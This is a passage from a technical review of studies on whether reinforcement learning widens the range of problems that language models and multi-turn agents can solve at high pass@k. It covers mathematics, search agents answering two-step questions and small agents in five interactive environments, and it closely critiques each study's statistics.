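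Training had strengthened certain directions in the model's internal activations, most of them connected with arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and other formatting. Adding these directions to the starting model's activations produced the same effect without training it, raising its strict score to 19.2%. In a separate comparison, worked examples in the prompt raised a starting model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost level with the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with the trained model's 61.4%, so a better prompt accounts for only about a third of the gain there.

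Longer training improved the correctness of answers as well as their format. When a run that seemed to have levelled off was continued for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The earlier plateau had come from a learning rate that shrank towards zero. However, the score again measures only single attempts, and the paper did not test whether the additional problems had been out of reach with repeated sampling.

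### Adding a teacher

The largest reported gains at high k come from the curriculum method of Cai and colleagues, which adds a stronger model's solutions. Before each of its three rounds, the method samples the current model 256 times on every training problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. The stronger model then writes solutions for 20 to 43 problems that the current model either never solves or solves only after more than 32 attempts. The current model learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with GRPO on problems that are hard but within its reach.

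The method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks. There were 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained model solved 226 of them. By calculation from the totals, it also failed in 38 cases that the starting model had solved. In the ProRL models, by contrast, losses far outnumbered gains.

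The teacher's solutions can contain steps that the model would hardly ever have produced itself, so solving new problems after training on them does not show that reinforcement learning discovered anything. Each model received at most 103 of these solutions over the three rounds, probably too few to teach the answers to hundreds of other problems directly. They may have taught a general habit, since the teacher was prompted to check its work halfway through and to try an alternative method. Comparison with a model trained only on the teacher's solutions would show how much GRPO contributed.

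The starting models' scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 17.7% of MATH500 at the first attempt, but Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, scores 15.2%, far below the 49.8% of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on response length or a strict answer format could explain these scores, in which case part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit or present the answer correctly. The paper is also inconsistent about how many problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaves unsolved. The benchmark percentages imply 53, but the problem-by-problem count is 86.

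In the same study, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but its effects varied widely. It raised pass@256 by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME questions and lowered it by 18.2 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500. With Qwen3-8B, plain training raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks without a teacher and beat the curriculum method on two of them.

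## A search agent answering two-step questions

In April 2026, Zhai and colleagues reported that the single-turn result does not hold for an agent with a search tool. With 64 attempts per question, their trained agent solved 81 of 100 two-step questions and its starting model solved 77. With one attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model. They conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do. The experiment is careful in several ways, but a difference of four questions is too small to support that conclusion.

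### How the agent was trained and tested

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The search questions came from the dataset introduced in *HotpotQA* (2018), whose questions about Wikipedia articles usually draw on two paragraphs. Some are comparison questions, such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively, where the agent can plan both searches from the question alone. Others are two-step questions, which *HotpotQA* calls bridge questions. In these, like the earlier one about the director of Film X, the second search depends on what the agent finds in the first.

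Each question came with its own ten paragraphs, two containing the evidence and eight distractors. The search tool returned the single paragraph that best matched the words of the query. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capital letters, articles and final punctuation.

Zhai and colleagues trained two models on the same 200 questions, half of each kind. The first learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a limit of five searches. In each of 1,000 training steps, the model made eight attempts at each of two questions, so it attempted every question 80 times. The second learned by supervised fine-tuning on one scripted solution per question. The script searched for the titles of the two evidence paragraphs, which the HotpotQA annotations supply, and then gave the answer.

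The test used 100 new questions of each kind, plus 100 MATH-500 problems as a control, since neither model had trained on mathematics. The models had no search tool for the mathematics problems. For the search questions, each model made 64 attempts under each limit of zero, one, two, three and five searches.

### What each model solved

The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with a limit of five searches on the search questions.

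| 100 problems of each kind | Starting model | GRPO | SFT | GRPO gained / lost | SFT gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Two-step questions | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 / 1 | 3 / 7 |

The counts for GRPO's expansion are identical on comparison and two-step questions, though Zhai and colleagues call the first expansion small and the second substantial. The two kinds of question differ in how the success rate, shown here in percent, changes with the number of attempts.

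| Attempts | Comparison, starting model | Comparison, GRPO | Two-step, starting model | Two-step, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 27.8 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 43.4 | 60.3 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| 16 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| 64 | 82 | 86 | 77 | 81 |

On comparison questions, the GRPO model leads by 17 points at four attempts but by only 4 points at 64, a narrowing that mostly fits sharpening. On two-step questions, the starting model is ahead at one attempt, but the GRPO model overtakes it at around four and has its largest lead at 64. This pattern is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics and is the paper's main evidence for expansion.

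Training raised single-attempt success only slightly, from 27.5% to 30.7% averaged over both kinds of search question. In single-turn training, the losses at large k tended to grow as training went on, so a run with such a small gain may have stopped before they appeared.

### Whether the gain could be chance

The GRPO model gained five two-step questions and lost one. If training had made no difference, each of these six changes would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. On mathematics, the GRPO model gained three problems and lost three, which shows how much turnover to expect without any real effect. The SFT model, whose training contained no mathematics, gained five mathematics problems and lost none, a more uneven split than GRPO's on two-step questions.

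Pooling the two kinds of search question strengthens the case. GRPO then has ten gains and two losses, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the final model solves somewhat more search questions in 64 attempts than the starting model does, but it doesn't support the idea that the gain is specific to two-step questions.

The gain also depended on when training stopped. At step 850, the GRPO model solved 78 two-step and 83 comparison questions, only one more of each than the starting model. At step 1,000 it solved 81 and 86, although the training reward showed no upward trend between those steps. A second run, which added a small bonus for retrieving unusual sets of paragraphs, ended early at step 700 because of a memory conflict on the shared computers. Its last saved model gained four two-step questions and lost three.

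Zhai and colleagues defend the result with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by simulating repeated experiments. For each question, they took the observed success rate as the true one and redrew 64 attempts 1,000 times. But a question with no successes has an observed rate of zero, so it stays unsolved in every simulation. They therefore assumed that the starting model could never solve the questions it failed, when the experiment was meant to test whether it could.

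They also note that the simulated number of newly solved two-step questions, between 2 and 8, is clearly above zero. But this count can't be negative, and two runs of an unchanged model would usually produce some newly solved questions. For mathematics, where the paper reports no effect, the corresponding interval is also above zero, at 1 to 6.

The same simulations show that the sets of solved questions are fragile. The GRPO model solved an average of 77.2 two-step questions in them, with an interval of 74 to 80, which is below the actual result of 81. The questions that drop out are those the model rarely solved. A question solved once in 64 attempts goes unsolved in about 36% of the simulations, so an average loss of nearly four questions means that the model solved at least ten of the 81 in only a few attempts.

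### What 64 attempts leave open

Both models were still improving at 64 attempts. Between 16 and 64 attempts, the starting model's score on two-step questions rose by 9.5 points, or nearly five per doubling. At that pace it would solve about 81 or 82 with 128 attempts, as many as the GRPO model solved with 64. The GRPO model was gaining about six points per doubling, so it might well stay ahead when both models get the same number of attempts. But the starting model might well solve the five newly solved questions if given a few hundred attempts, since 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6% per attempt, as calculated earlier.

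Zhai and colleagues checked whether 64 attempts were enough by recalculating their scores from random subsets of 32 and 48 attempts, and found little change. These subsets are too small to give a score for k = 64, the only value of k at which they count newly solved questions, so the check doesn't cover that count.

Sampling temperature is another possible explanation. On two-step questions, the GRPO model succeeded slightly less often per attempt, solved more questions in 64 attempts, and produced more varied searches. On comparison questions with a limit of two searches, single-attempt success likewise fell from 31.6% to 29.9% while the number solved rose from 82 to 85. A higher temperature can have the same effects, as it did with Codex. If GRPO mainly made the agent's behaviour more random, the starting model might solve as many questions when sampled at a higher temperature.

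All the tests used a temperature of 0.7. Zhai and colleagues list a temperature sweep among the most important next experiments, though they have the opposite concern, that training might have made the model less random. They also planned to test a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model for a revised version of the paper. Zhu and colleagues later used the same metric on other tasks. They cite the result as evidence of expansion but did not rerun the experiment.

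### Whether the questions needed two searches

According to the paper, the expansion occurs because two-step questions require the agent to chain searches, and reinforcement learning teaches it to do so. If that explanation is right, GRPO's advantage should appear once the agent is allowed a second search. The next table shows the number of two-step questions solved in 64 attempts under each search limit.

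| Searches allowed | Starting model | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

GRPO leads by four questions with one, two or five searches. Its largest lead, six questions, comes with no search. The training therefore helped even when the agent had no searches to chain. Each row comes from fresh attempts, which suggests that the lead is not just luck in one batch of 64. But every row uses the same 100 questions, so the lead could still reflect luck in which questions were chosen.

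Many of these questions probably do not need two steps. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes a manual check of 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA with their distractor paragraphs. Only 27 required reasoning over more than one paragraph. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distractors were weak, and the answer's type was usually enough to pick it out. For example, a question might ask what government position an actress held, and only one of the ten paragraphs might be about an actress who held one. Searching for that paragraph is harder than picking it out of the ten, but a query using the question's own words may well find it.

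A cleaner test would use only the 33 questions that the starting model could not solve with one search. An even better test would use questions designed so that nobody could guess the intermediate answer or find it by chance.

Some scores also fall as the search limit rises, although the metric should not. The GRPO model solved 80 two-step questions with two searches and 78 with three, and the SFT model solved 75 with three and 73 with five. With fresh attempts for each limit, repeated sampling would be expected to produce differences of two questions, which is half the claimed expansion.

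The starting model's much larger decline on comparison questions when the limit rises from two searches to five must come from a change in behaviour. The prompt allows several searches but does not mention a limit. Perhaps a low limit forces the model to answer while it still has what it needs, and a higher one lets it carry on searching. The GRPO model dropped only from 29.9% to 27.8%, so most of its nine-point advantage at five searches comes from avoiding the starting model's decline.

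Answer format probably matters as well. With no searches allowed and 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 6 comparison questions, the GRPO model 24 and the SFT model 67. On a question with two named options, a model that picked one at random each time would almost certainly be right at least once. The starting model must usually have given no answer, or one that the checker rejected, such as a full sentence instead of a name. Grading every response twice, as Du and colleagues did, would show how many of the newly solved questions the starting model had already answered correctly but in wording the checker rejected.

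### GRPO against imitation

The clearest difference in the experiment is between the two trained models. GRPO solved nine two-step questions that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that GRPO missed. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because this is the strongest of several comparisons in the paper, but the evidence is still much stronger than GRPO's 5-to-1 split against the starting model.

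However, GRPO's eight-question lead over the SFT model doesn't show that it solves questions the starting model couldn't reach by sampling. Half of that lead comes from the SFT model scoring four questions below the starting model. Even that drop may be due to chance, because the SFT model lost seven questions and gained three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

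Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to the learning signal, since both models trained on the same questions. But GRPO learned from 16,000 attempts over about 55 hours on one graphics processor, while SFT made three passes through 200 scripted solutions in about 12 minutes. The script also had the exact titles of both evidence paragraphs in advance, so its solutions show what to search for but not how an agent could work that out or what to do when a search fails.

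This may explain why the SFT model's searches became so uniform. In 64 attempts at a two-step question, it produced an average of 14.7 different sequences of queries, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 for the GRPO model. Extra attempts help less when they repeat the same searches. Fine-tuning the starting model on its own successful attempts at the 200 questions would test whether imitation itself was the cause. If that model also solved fewer two-step questions, the learning-signal explanation would be much stronger.

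### How the trained agent's behaviour changed

Zhai and colleagues argue that GRPO mainly improved how the agent uses the paragraphs it finds, and changed its searches less. As part of their evidence, they measured the starting model's perplexity on 200 successful GRPO attempts at two-step questions. Perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 48% per token, and 3.08 on the agent's written reasoning and answers, which corresponds to about 32%.

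That gap may not come from training. Queries are easy to predict because they often repeat a name from the question or the last paragraph, while a thought can be worded in many ways. The SFT model's successful attempts show almost the same ratio, at 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning, even though its searches had changed drastically. The comparison lacks the starting model's perplexity on its own successful attempts.

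The paper's count of new search strategies has a similar weakness. Of the GRPO model's query sequences, 83.9% never appeared among the starting model's 64 attempts at the same question. But the starting model rarely repeats a sequence, so a second batch of its own attempts would also contain many new sequences.

In a third test, Zhai and colleagues took the queries and paragraphs from a model's first successful attempt at each question it had solved, removed its reasoning, and asked each of the two models for a final answer. With the starting model's searches, the starting model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly and the GRPO model 11. With the GRPO model's searches, both answered 12 of 81 correctly. These differences are far too small to show which part of the behaviour improved. Zhai and colleagues interpret them as weak evidence that the searching improved, contrary to their main account.

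The low scores are more striking than the differences. Both models failed on more than 85% of the sets of paragraphs, even though every set came from an attempt that had ended in a correct answer. The swap used a new prompt and cut the answer off at the first line break, which left no room for the step-by-step thoughts the agent normally writes. The task was therefore quite unlike the one the models had been trained for.

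Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, ran a better-controlled swap in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, using an SFT model and a reinforcement-learning model from the same training project. Whenever either model was exactly two actions from finishing a task, they restored that position with its full history and let each model continue from it. In rooms not used in training, the reinforcement-learning model finished from 95.7% of 115 such positions and the SFT model from 56.5%. The reinforcement-learning model succeeded from every position where the SFT model did, plus 45 more. It also got within two actions of success in 82.5% of its attempts, compared with 13.3% for the SFT model.

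So in that game, reinforcement learning improved both the approach and the finish, and the swap was sensitive enough to detect both improvements. Liu and Qian did not include the model from before fine-tuning or allow many attempts from each position, so their result concerns reliability and does not settle whether training took the agent beyond what its base model could reach by sampling.

### The five newly solved questions

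The most specific evidence comes from the attempts at the five two-step questions that only the GRPO model solved. In all five, the starting model's first search found the right paragraph, but its second rephrased the first question, was too specific to find the second paragraph, or used the wrong name from the first paragraph. The GRPO model began with nearly the same search, then wrote a shorter thought and copied the connecting name exactly.

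Training could plausibly reinforce copying a name exactly, especially with a search tool that matches words. A 7-billion-parameter model can already do this, so the starting model probably had a low but nonzero chance of taking the right second step on these questions. The paper does not report how many of the GRPO model's 64 attempts at each question succeeded. Thirty successes would suggest a real change, while one or two could be luck.

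### Expansion by reweighting

According to Zhai and colleagues, GRPO reweights the starting model's existing strategies, making some more likely "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". They add that this can enlarge the set of questions the agent solves only if the starting model already contains, at low probability, strategies that work.

This account contradicts their formal definition of expansion, which requires that the starting model could never solve the question. It fits only expansion within a stated budget, where raising a very low success rate is enough.

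Yue and colleagues also describe single-turn training as a redistribution of probability, so the disagreement is about which solutions gain probability. In the mathematics runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, common solutions became more common and rare ones rarer. On the two-step questions, GRPO would have had to make some rare solutions more common while slightly lowering the average success rate. A general habit such as copying names exactly could have this effect, and so could greater randomness in sampling.

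### A larger search agent

*KARL* (2026) reports a bigger effect in a search agent trained from GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger open model, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. One version was trained for three rounds on biomedical questions that receive a graded score. Its best score from two attempts was, on average, higher than the starting model's best from sixteen. The trained version scored higher at every number of attempts up to sixteen, with no sign of the gap closing.

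Another version trained on questions that require combining several clues, with up to 200 steps per attempt. The starting model had failed some of the training questions in all 16 attempts. The trained model solved 37.2% of these at least once in its own 16 attempts. They had been filtered out before training, so the model must have improved on them by learning from other questions. This supports the earlier point that a task can become solvable even when it never provides a learning signal itself.

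Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a question was out of reach, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%. If the starting model had a 3% success rate on each question, a second batch of 16 attempts without any training would solve 39% of them. *KARL* reports no such second batch. Training clearly made the agent better, since it began to solve every time a third of the questions it had solved only sometimes. But the experiment does not show whether training brought new questions within reach or only raised the success rate on questions the starting model could already solve occasionally.

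Some of the improvement came from learning when to stop. The starting model often used all 200 steps on the clue questions without settling on an answer, and most of the questions with the longest attempts went unsolved. After its first round of training, a version trained on both kinds of question took a median of 20 steps on newly generated clue questions, compared with 50 for the starting model on the earlier set. On 87 test questions for which every model found all the necessary documents, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32 over two rounds, while accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. When the starting model failed on these questions, it had the evidence but kept searching or drew the wrong conclusion.

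## Small agents in five interactive environments

The search agent's lead was a handful of questions on one benchmark. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested for the same effect in mazes, programming, tool use, databases and terminal work, with two small models and three training algorithms. In every setting they report, the trained model stays ahead of its starting model as the number of attempts grows, up to 128 in the main experiments. But the lead depends on the number of turns. With a quarter of the usual turns, models trained with GRPO solve no more tasks than the starting models, and usually fewer.

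### What the agents had to do

The starting models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They worked in five environments:

| Environment | What the agent does in one turn | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | moves one square through a grid maze towards a goal | 70 |
| DeepCoder-MT | submits a complete program and reads the results of its tests | 10 |
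| BFCL-v3 | calls a software function with suitable arguments and reads what it returns | 24 |
| InterCode-SQL | submits a database query and reads the result | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench | runs a command in a computer's terminal and reads the output | 50 |

Zhu and colleagues generated separate FrozenLake mazes for training and testing. For BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), they trained the agents in tool environments from another project. For Terminal-Bench, they trained them on tasks from *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe that generates large numbers of terminal environments. Any gain on BFCL or Terminal-Bench therefore had to carry over from different tasks.

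All three algorithms use 16 attempts per task and reward only final success, but they assign credit to actions differently. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the outcome from each point in an attempt, and gives more credit to actions that improve the predicted outcome. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) starts with GRPO's credit and adjusts it by comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

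### Up to 128 attempts

For both sizes of Qwen3, all three algorithms raise the model's pass@k curve above the starting model's. The same holds on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are closest to real computer work, and for two models outside the Qwen3 family, InternVL3.5-8B in FrozenLake and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in DeepCoder-MT. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training, unlike single-turn training, can take a model beyond what its starting model reaches by repeated sampling.

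So many results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to luck, even though the comparisons are not fully independent (the three algorithms share starting models and test tasks). The programming result is the most interesting because Yue and colleagues found that in single-turn programming, the starting model overtakes the trained one when both get enough attempts. In DeepCoder-MT, the starting model still trails at 128 attempts, even though each attempt can include ten programs, or up to 1,280 per problem.

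Zhai and colleagues counted the questions their agent gained and lost, but Zhu and colleagues report only average curves, so it is harder to say what the lead consists of. If each model made exactly 128 attempts, a higher average at that point means that the trained model solved more tasks, so at least some of them were new. A net gain of 10 tasks, for example, could come from gaining 12 and losing 2, or from gaining 40 and losing 30. Comparing the tasks newly solved with GRPO, PPO and GiGPO would be a good check. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if all three newly solved the same tasks, whereas three quite different lists would suggest ordinary turnover. Even a task that the starting model fails 128 times may have a success rate of up to 2.3%.

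The trained model's lead over its base seems to shrink with more attempts, as it does under sharpening. During GRPO training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward per attempt rose by 0.331, which for an all-or-nothing reward means 33 more successes per hundred attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the trained Qwen3-4B leads by 10.7 percentage points. If both figures describe the same model on similar problems, two thirds of the lead disappears between one attempt and eight. The curves show that some of the lead remains at up to 128 attempts.

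Reinforcement learning does not always widen what a Qwen3 model can solve. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes single-turn reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, starting from an early version of Qwen3-8B. Average single-attempt accuracy rose from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME24 and from 42.8% to 55.5% on AIME25, while pass@64 stayed at 90.0% and 83.3% respectively. Each set has only 30 questions, so the test is coarse, but the result matches the usual pattern for single-turn training, so training over multiple turns probably does make a difference.

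### A quarter of the turns

Zhu and colleagues then fixed the number of attempts at eight and varied the turn limit. The table gives pass@8, in percent, for GRPO.

| Model and environment | Quarter of the turns, starting model | Quarter of the turns, GRPO | All turns, starting model | All turns, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| 4B, DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
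| 4B, BFCL-v3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| 4B, InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| 8B, FrozenLake | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| 8B, DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| 8B, BFCL-v3 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| 8B, InterCode-SQL | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

GRPO leads in all eight comparisons with all or half of the turns. With a quarter of the turns, it trails in seven and ties in one.

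Tasks that become impossible under a tight limit do not explain this. The programming and database tasks can all still be solved in one turn, and in the mazes and tool tasks both models score well below the highest score possible under the limit.

GRPO helps more when the models have more turns, which suggests that it did not mainly teach them to write actions in the required format. A malformed action wastes a turn, so better formatting should have helped at least as much under a tight turn limit.

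These scores are weak evidence about expansion, however, because eight attempts are too few to rule out sharpening. A comparison at 128 attempts under each turn limit would be more informative.

The starting models may also have been performing below their ability. With all the turns in FrozenLake, the 8-billion-parameter model solves 58.5% of mazes in eight attempts, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model's 61.6%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to understand mazes less well. Its default approach probably suits this environment badly, and correcting that could account for part of its large gain.

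### Training with varied turn limits

GRPO's reward is the same whether a program passes its tests on the second turn or the tenth, so the agents had no incentive to finish early. They also always trained with the full number of turns, so the turn limit stated in the prompt was never short.

To change this, Zhu and colleagues introduced BudgetMix. For each group of attempts at a task, it randomly picks a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full number, in steps of 10%. The prompt includes the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. The rest of the training stays the same. An earlier method, in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), also varied how much interaction training allowed, but followed a planned curriculum.

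BudgetMix removes the weakness, beating the starting model at a quarter of the turns in all 24 combinations of two models, four environments and three algorithms. It beats ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the turns and 1.3 points with all the turns. In DeepCoder-MT, with a quarter of the turns, the smaller model's pass@8 is 38.1% after BudgetMix, 29.2% after ordinary GRPO and 34.0% before training. The larger model's figures, in the same order, are 45.5%, 31.5% and 42.8%.

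So the losses under tight limits come from training with a single generous limit and are not inevitable with multi-turn reinforcement learning. The result is also evidence against the idea that such training helps only on long attempts. It does not show whether the models learned better actions or learned to read the stated limit and work faster when it is low. Running a BudgetMix model under a short limit while its prompt states a long one would distinguish between these explanations.

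More precise credit assignment also helps where it is available. In FrozenLake with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO raises the smaller model from 30.3% to 38.4%, and PPO raises it to 38.5%. Rewarding each move according to its calculated value has a similar effect. In DeepCoder-MT, attempts rarely pass through the same state twice, so GiGPO has little to compare. With a quarter of the turns there, all three algorithms leave both models worse than before training, and the larger model drops from 42.8% to 28.7% with GiGPO.

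The way GRPO assigns credit may explain this. If an agent makes two bad moves, notices, and still reaches the goal, GRPO reinforces the bad moves along with the good ones because the whole attempt succeeded. Over many attempts, GRPO should still discourage the bad moves, since they appear more often in failures. But if the agent gets better at recovering, its mistakes lead to failure less often, and the pressure to avoid them weakens.

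### Whether single actions improved

To see what had changed, Zhu and colleagues compared the models one action at a time. They collected intermediate states, half from the starting model's attempts and half from the GRPO-trained model's, both based on Qwen3-4B. They then had each model generate 16 next actions from each state and compared the actions' average quality.

In FrozenLake, the quality of a move is the reward that perfect play would earn after it within the remaining turns, reduced by 5% for each further step. This can be calculated exactly. In DeepCoder-MT, the quality of a program is the share of tests it passes.

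The trained model did better in 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states. The starting model did not necessarily do better in the rest, because two models whose programs fail every test are tied. But the trained model's average quality was also slightly lower. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward per attempt rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single programs fell by 0.097.

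This is good evidence that the higher success rate does not come from generally better actions. But an action can score worse without making success less likely. If one move leads to the goal in 10 further steps and another in 12, the second scores 0.54 instead of 0.60, although both reach the goal well within 70 turns. Both also earn the same reward in training, so GRPO had no reason to prefer the faster one. In programming, the test score gives no credit for a program that fails but reveals where the fault lies. Some of the measured decline could therefore be a sensible response to having plenty of turns.

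The choice of states may also favour the starting model slightly. The decline during training was measured on a fixed set of 512 states, all taken from the starting model's attempts. As training changes how a model works and writes, those histories look less like its own.

Under BudgetMix, where slowness reduces the reward, the decline largely disappears. Single actions in DeepCoder-MT keep their quality or improve slightly during training, and a comparison on matched states shows a clear improvement over the starting model. This supports the view that ordinary GRPO made the agents slower because its reward didn't discourage slowness.

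### Recovery after an error

The trained model does have an advantage in states that follow a mistake. Zhu and colleagues created such states artificially. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the new state if it was further from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the current program and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests.

From these states, the trained model's next action was better in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT cases. When both models continued to the end, the trained model succeeded more often, at 51.3% versus 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% versus 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT.

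The first pair of figures is the stronger evidence, because it reverses the result for ordinary states. The success rates are harder to interpret, because the trained model completes more tasks in general and would probably also succeed more often from states without an error. Without success rates from those states, it is unclear how much of the 13- and 16-point leads is due to recovery.

The trained model's advantage also appears late in an attempt. In early turns, the starting model's actions are as good or better. This may be the same effect, because attempts that go well end early, so the late states come mostly from attempts that have already gone wrong.

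Artificial errors differ somewhat from the agent's own. A random step in a maze may interrupt a plan the agent has just described, and a program damaged by another model may contain faults the agent would never write. Zhu and colleagues themselves call these states proxies. The way an error is presented can also matter a great deal. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, keeping the text of a failed tool call the same but varying where it appeared in the conversation and whether the failed call stayed visible. These changes affected whether models retried, corrected the call or gave up.

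A smaller test on BFCL avoids the problem by using real errors. It covers 191 points at which a tool call had just failed, 100 from the starting model's attempts and 91 from the trained model's. Given the same history, the trained model corrected the call in its next action in 79 cases (41.4%) and the starting model in 52 (27.2%), a difference too large to put down to chance. This is the best evidence in the study that training improved recovery from the mistakes agents actually make.

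Recovering from errors probably helps agents finish tasks. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks may have both milder errors and higher completion rates, so these figures do not prove that recovery causes success.

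Recovery is not a new ability, since the starting model already corrects more than a quarter of its failed tool calls. But a modest improvement can look like expansion if a task requires several corrections. For example, if an agent must correct five errors in a row with one chance at each, then at the BFCL rates the starting model would succeed in 0.15% of attempts and the trained model in 1.2%. With 128 attempts, their chances of at least one success would be 17% and 79%.

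Some of the improvement may be possible without training. Woo and colleagues built a layer that repeats a tool's error message to the model in a new user turn, with a sentence on what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, and the added sentence does part of the diagnosis for the model. Still, the ToolMaze result shows that a small untrained model may fail to recover because of how it receives the error message.

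Letting the model reason at length may help too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and replaced parts of the conversation with wrong totals. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and this happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned before answering. Qwen3 can run with or without this reasoning, so if the starting models ran without it, switching it on might close part of the gap.

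### The probability of actions and of whole attempts

Zhu and colleagues also try to explain how a model can solve more tasks when its individual actions are no better. They argue that training makes it more reliable at stringing together actions that were already plausible under the starting model. Their evidence is the probabilities that the starting and trained models assign to recorded attempts on Terminal-Bench.

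For single actions, they use the negative log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so a higher value means a less probable action. Under the starting model, the trained model's actions average 12.20 and the starting model's own actions 10.25, and the two distributions overlap widely. These values must be totals over all the tokens of an action, as in the formula, although they describe them as per token. A per-token average of 12.20 would mean that the starting model typically gave each token a probability of about one in 200,000, too low for the actions to be called plausible. As totals, the averages correspond to a probability of about one in 200,000 for the exact text of one of the trained model's actions and one in 28,000 for one of the starting model's own.

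For whole attempts, they compare the probability of the same text, including the written reasoning, under the trained and starting models. The natural-log probability of the trained model's successful attempts is about 228 higher under the trained model than under the starting model, a factor of roughly 10^99. This difference is also larger for the trained model's attempts than for the starting model's when attempts of similar length at the same task are paired. It is larger by an average of 186 in 193 such pairs on Terminal-Bench and by an average of 806 in 283 pairs on BFCL.

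Such factors are less decisive than they sound because they accumulate from tiny differences over long texts. In an attempt of 5,000 tokens, a trained model that gives each token a probability about 5% higher than the base model does would reach a total of 228. The difference could lie anywhere in the text, including in the wording of the reasoning, which may not affect whether the task succeeds.

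The probability of one exact text does not measure the probability of success. Even when the starting model itself produces an attempt with 20 actions of average probability, the exact text of those actions alone has a probability of about one in 10^89. The likelihood analysis therefore shows only that training changed the model's behaviour over whole attempts.

The starting model's own successful attempts are also more probable under the trained model, by 26 on the same scale, or a factor of about 200 billion, which suggests sharpening. But a factor that large is impossible if the attempts were drawn from the starting model's unaltered probabilities. If the starting model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the probabilities of all its successful texts add up to 1%. Under the trained model they can add up to at most 100%, so a typical successful text can be at most about a hundred times more probable.

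The sampling settings probably explain the excess. At a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, the attempts consist mostly of tokens that the starting model already prefers. If training made the model more confident in those preferences, the trained model would give these tokens even higher probabilities. Part of the factor, for both models' attempts, would then reflect greater confidence rather than a newly learned way of combining actions.

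A more direct test would place the starting model partway through the trained model's successful attempts and measure how often it finishes from there, as Liu and Qian did with two trained models in their household game. If its success rate jumped after a particular action, the experimenter could sample the starting model just before that action to estimate how often it takes the same action or an equivalent one.

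### What the starting models could already do

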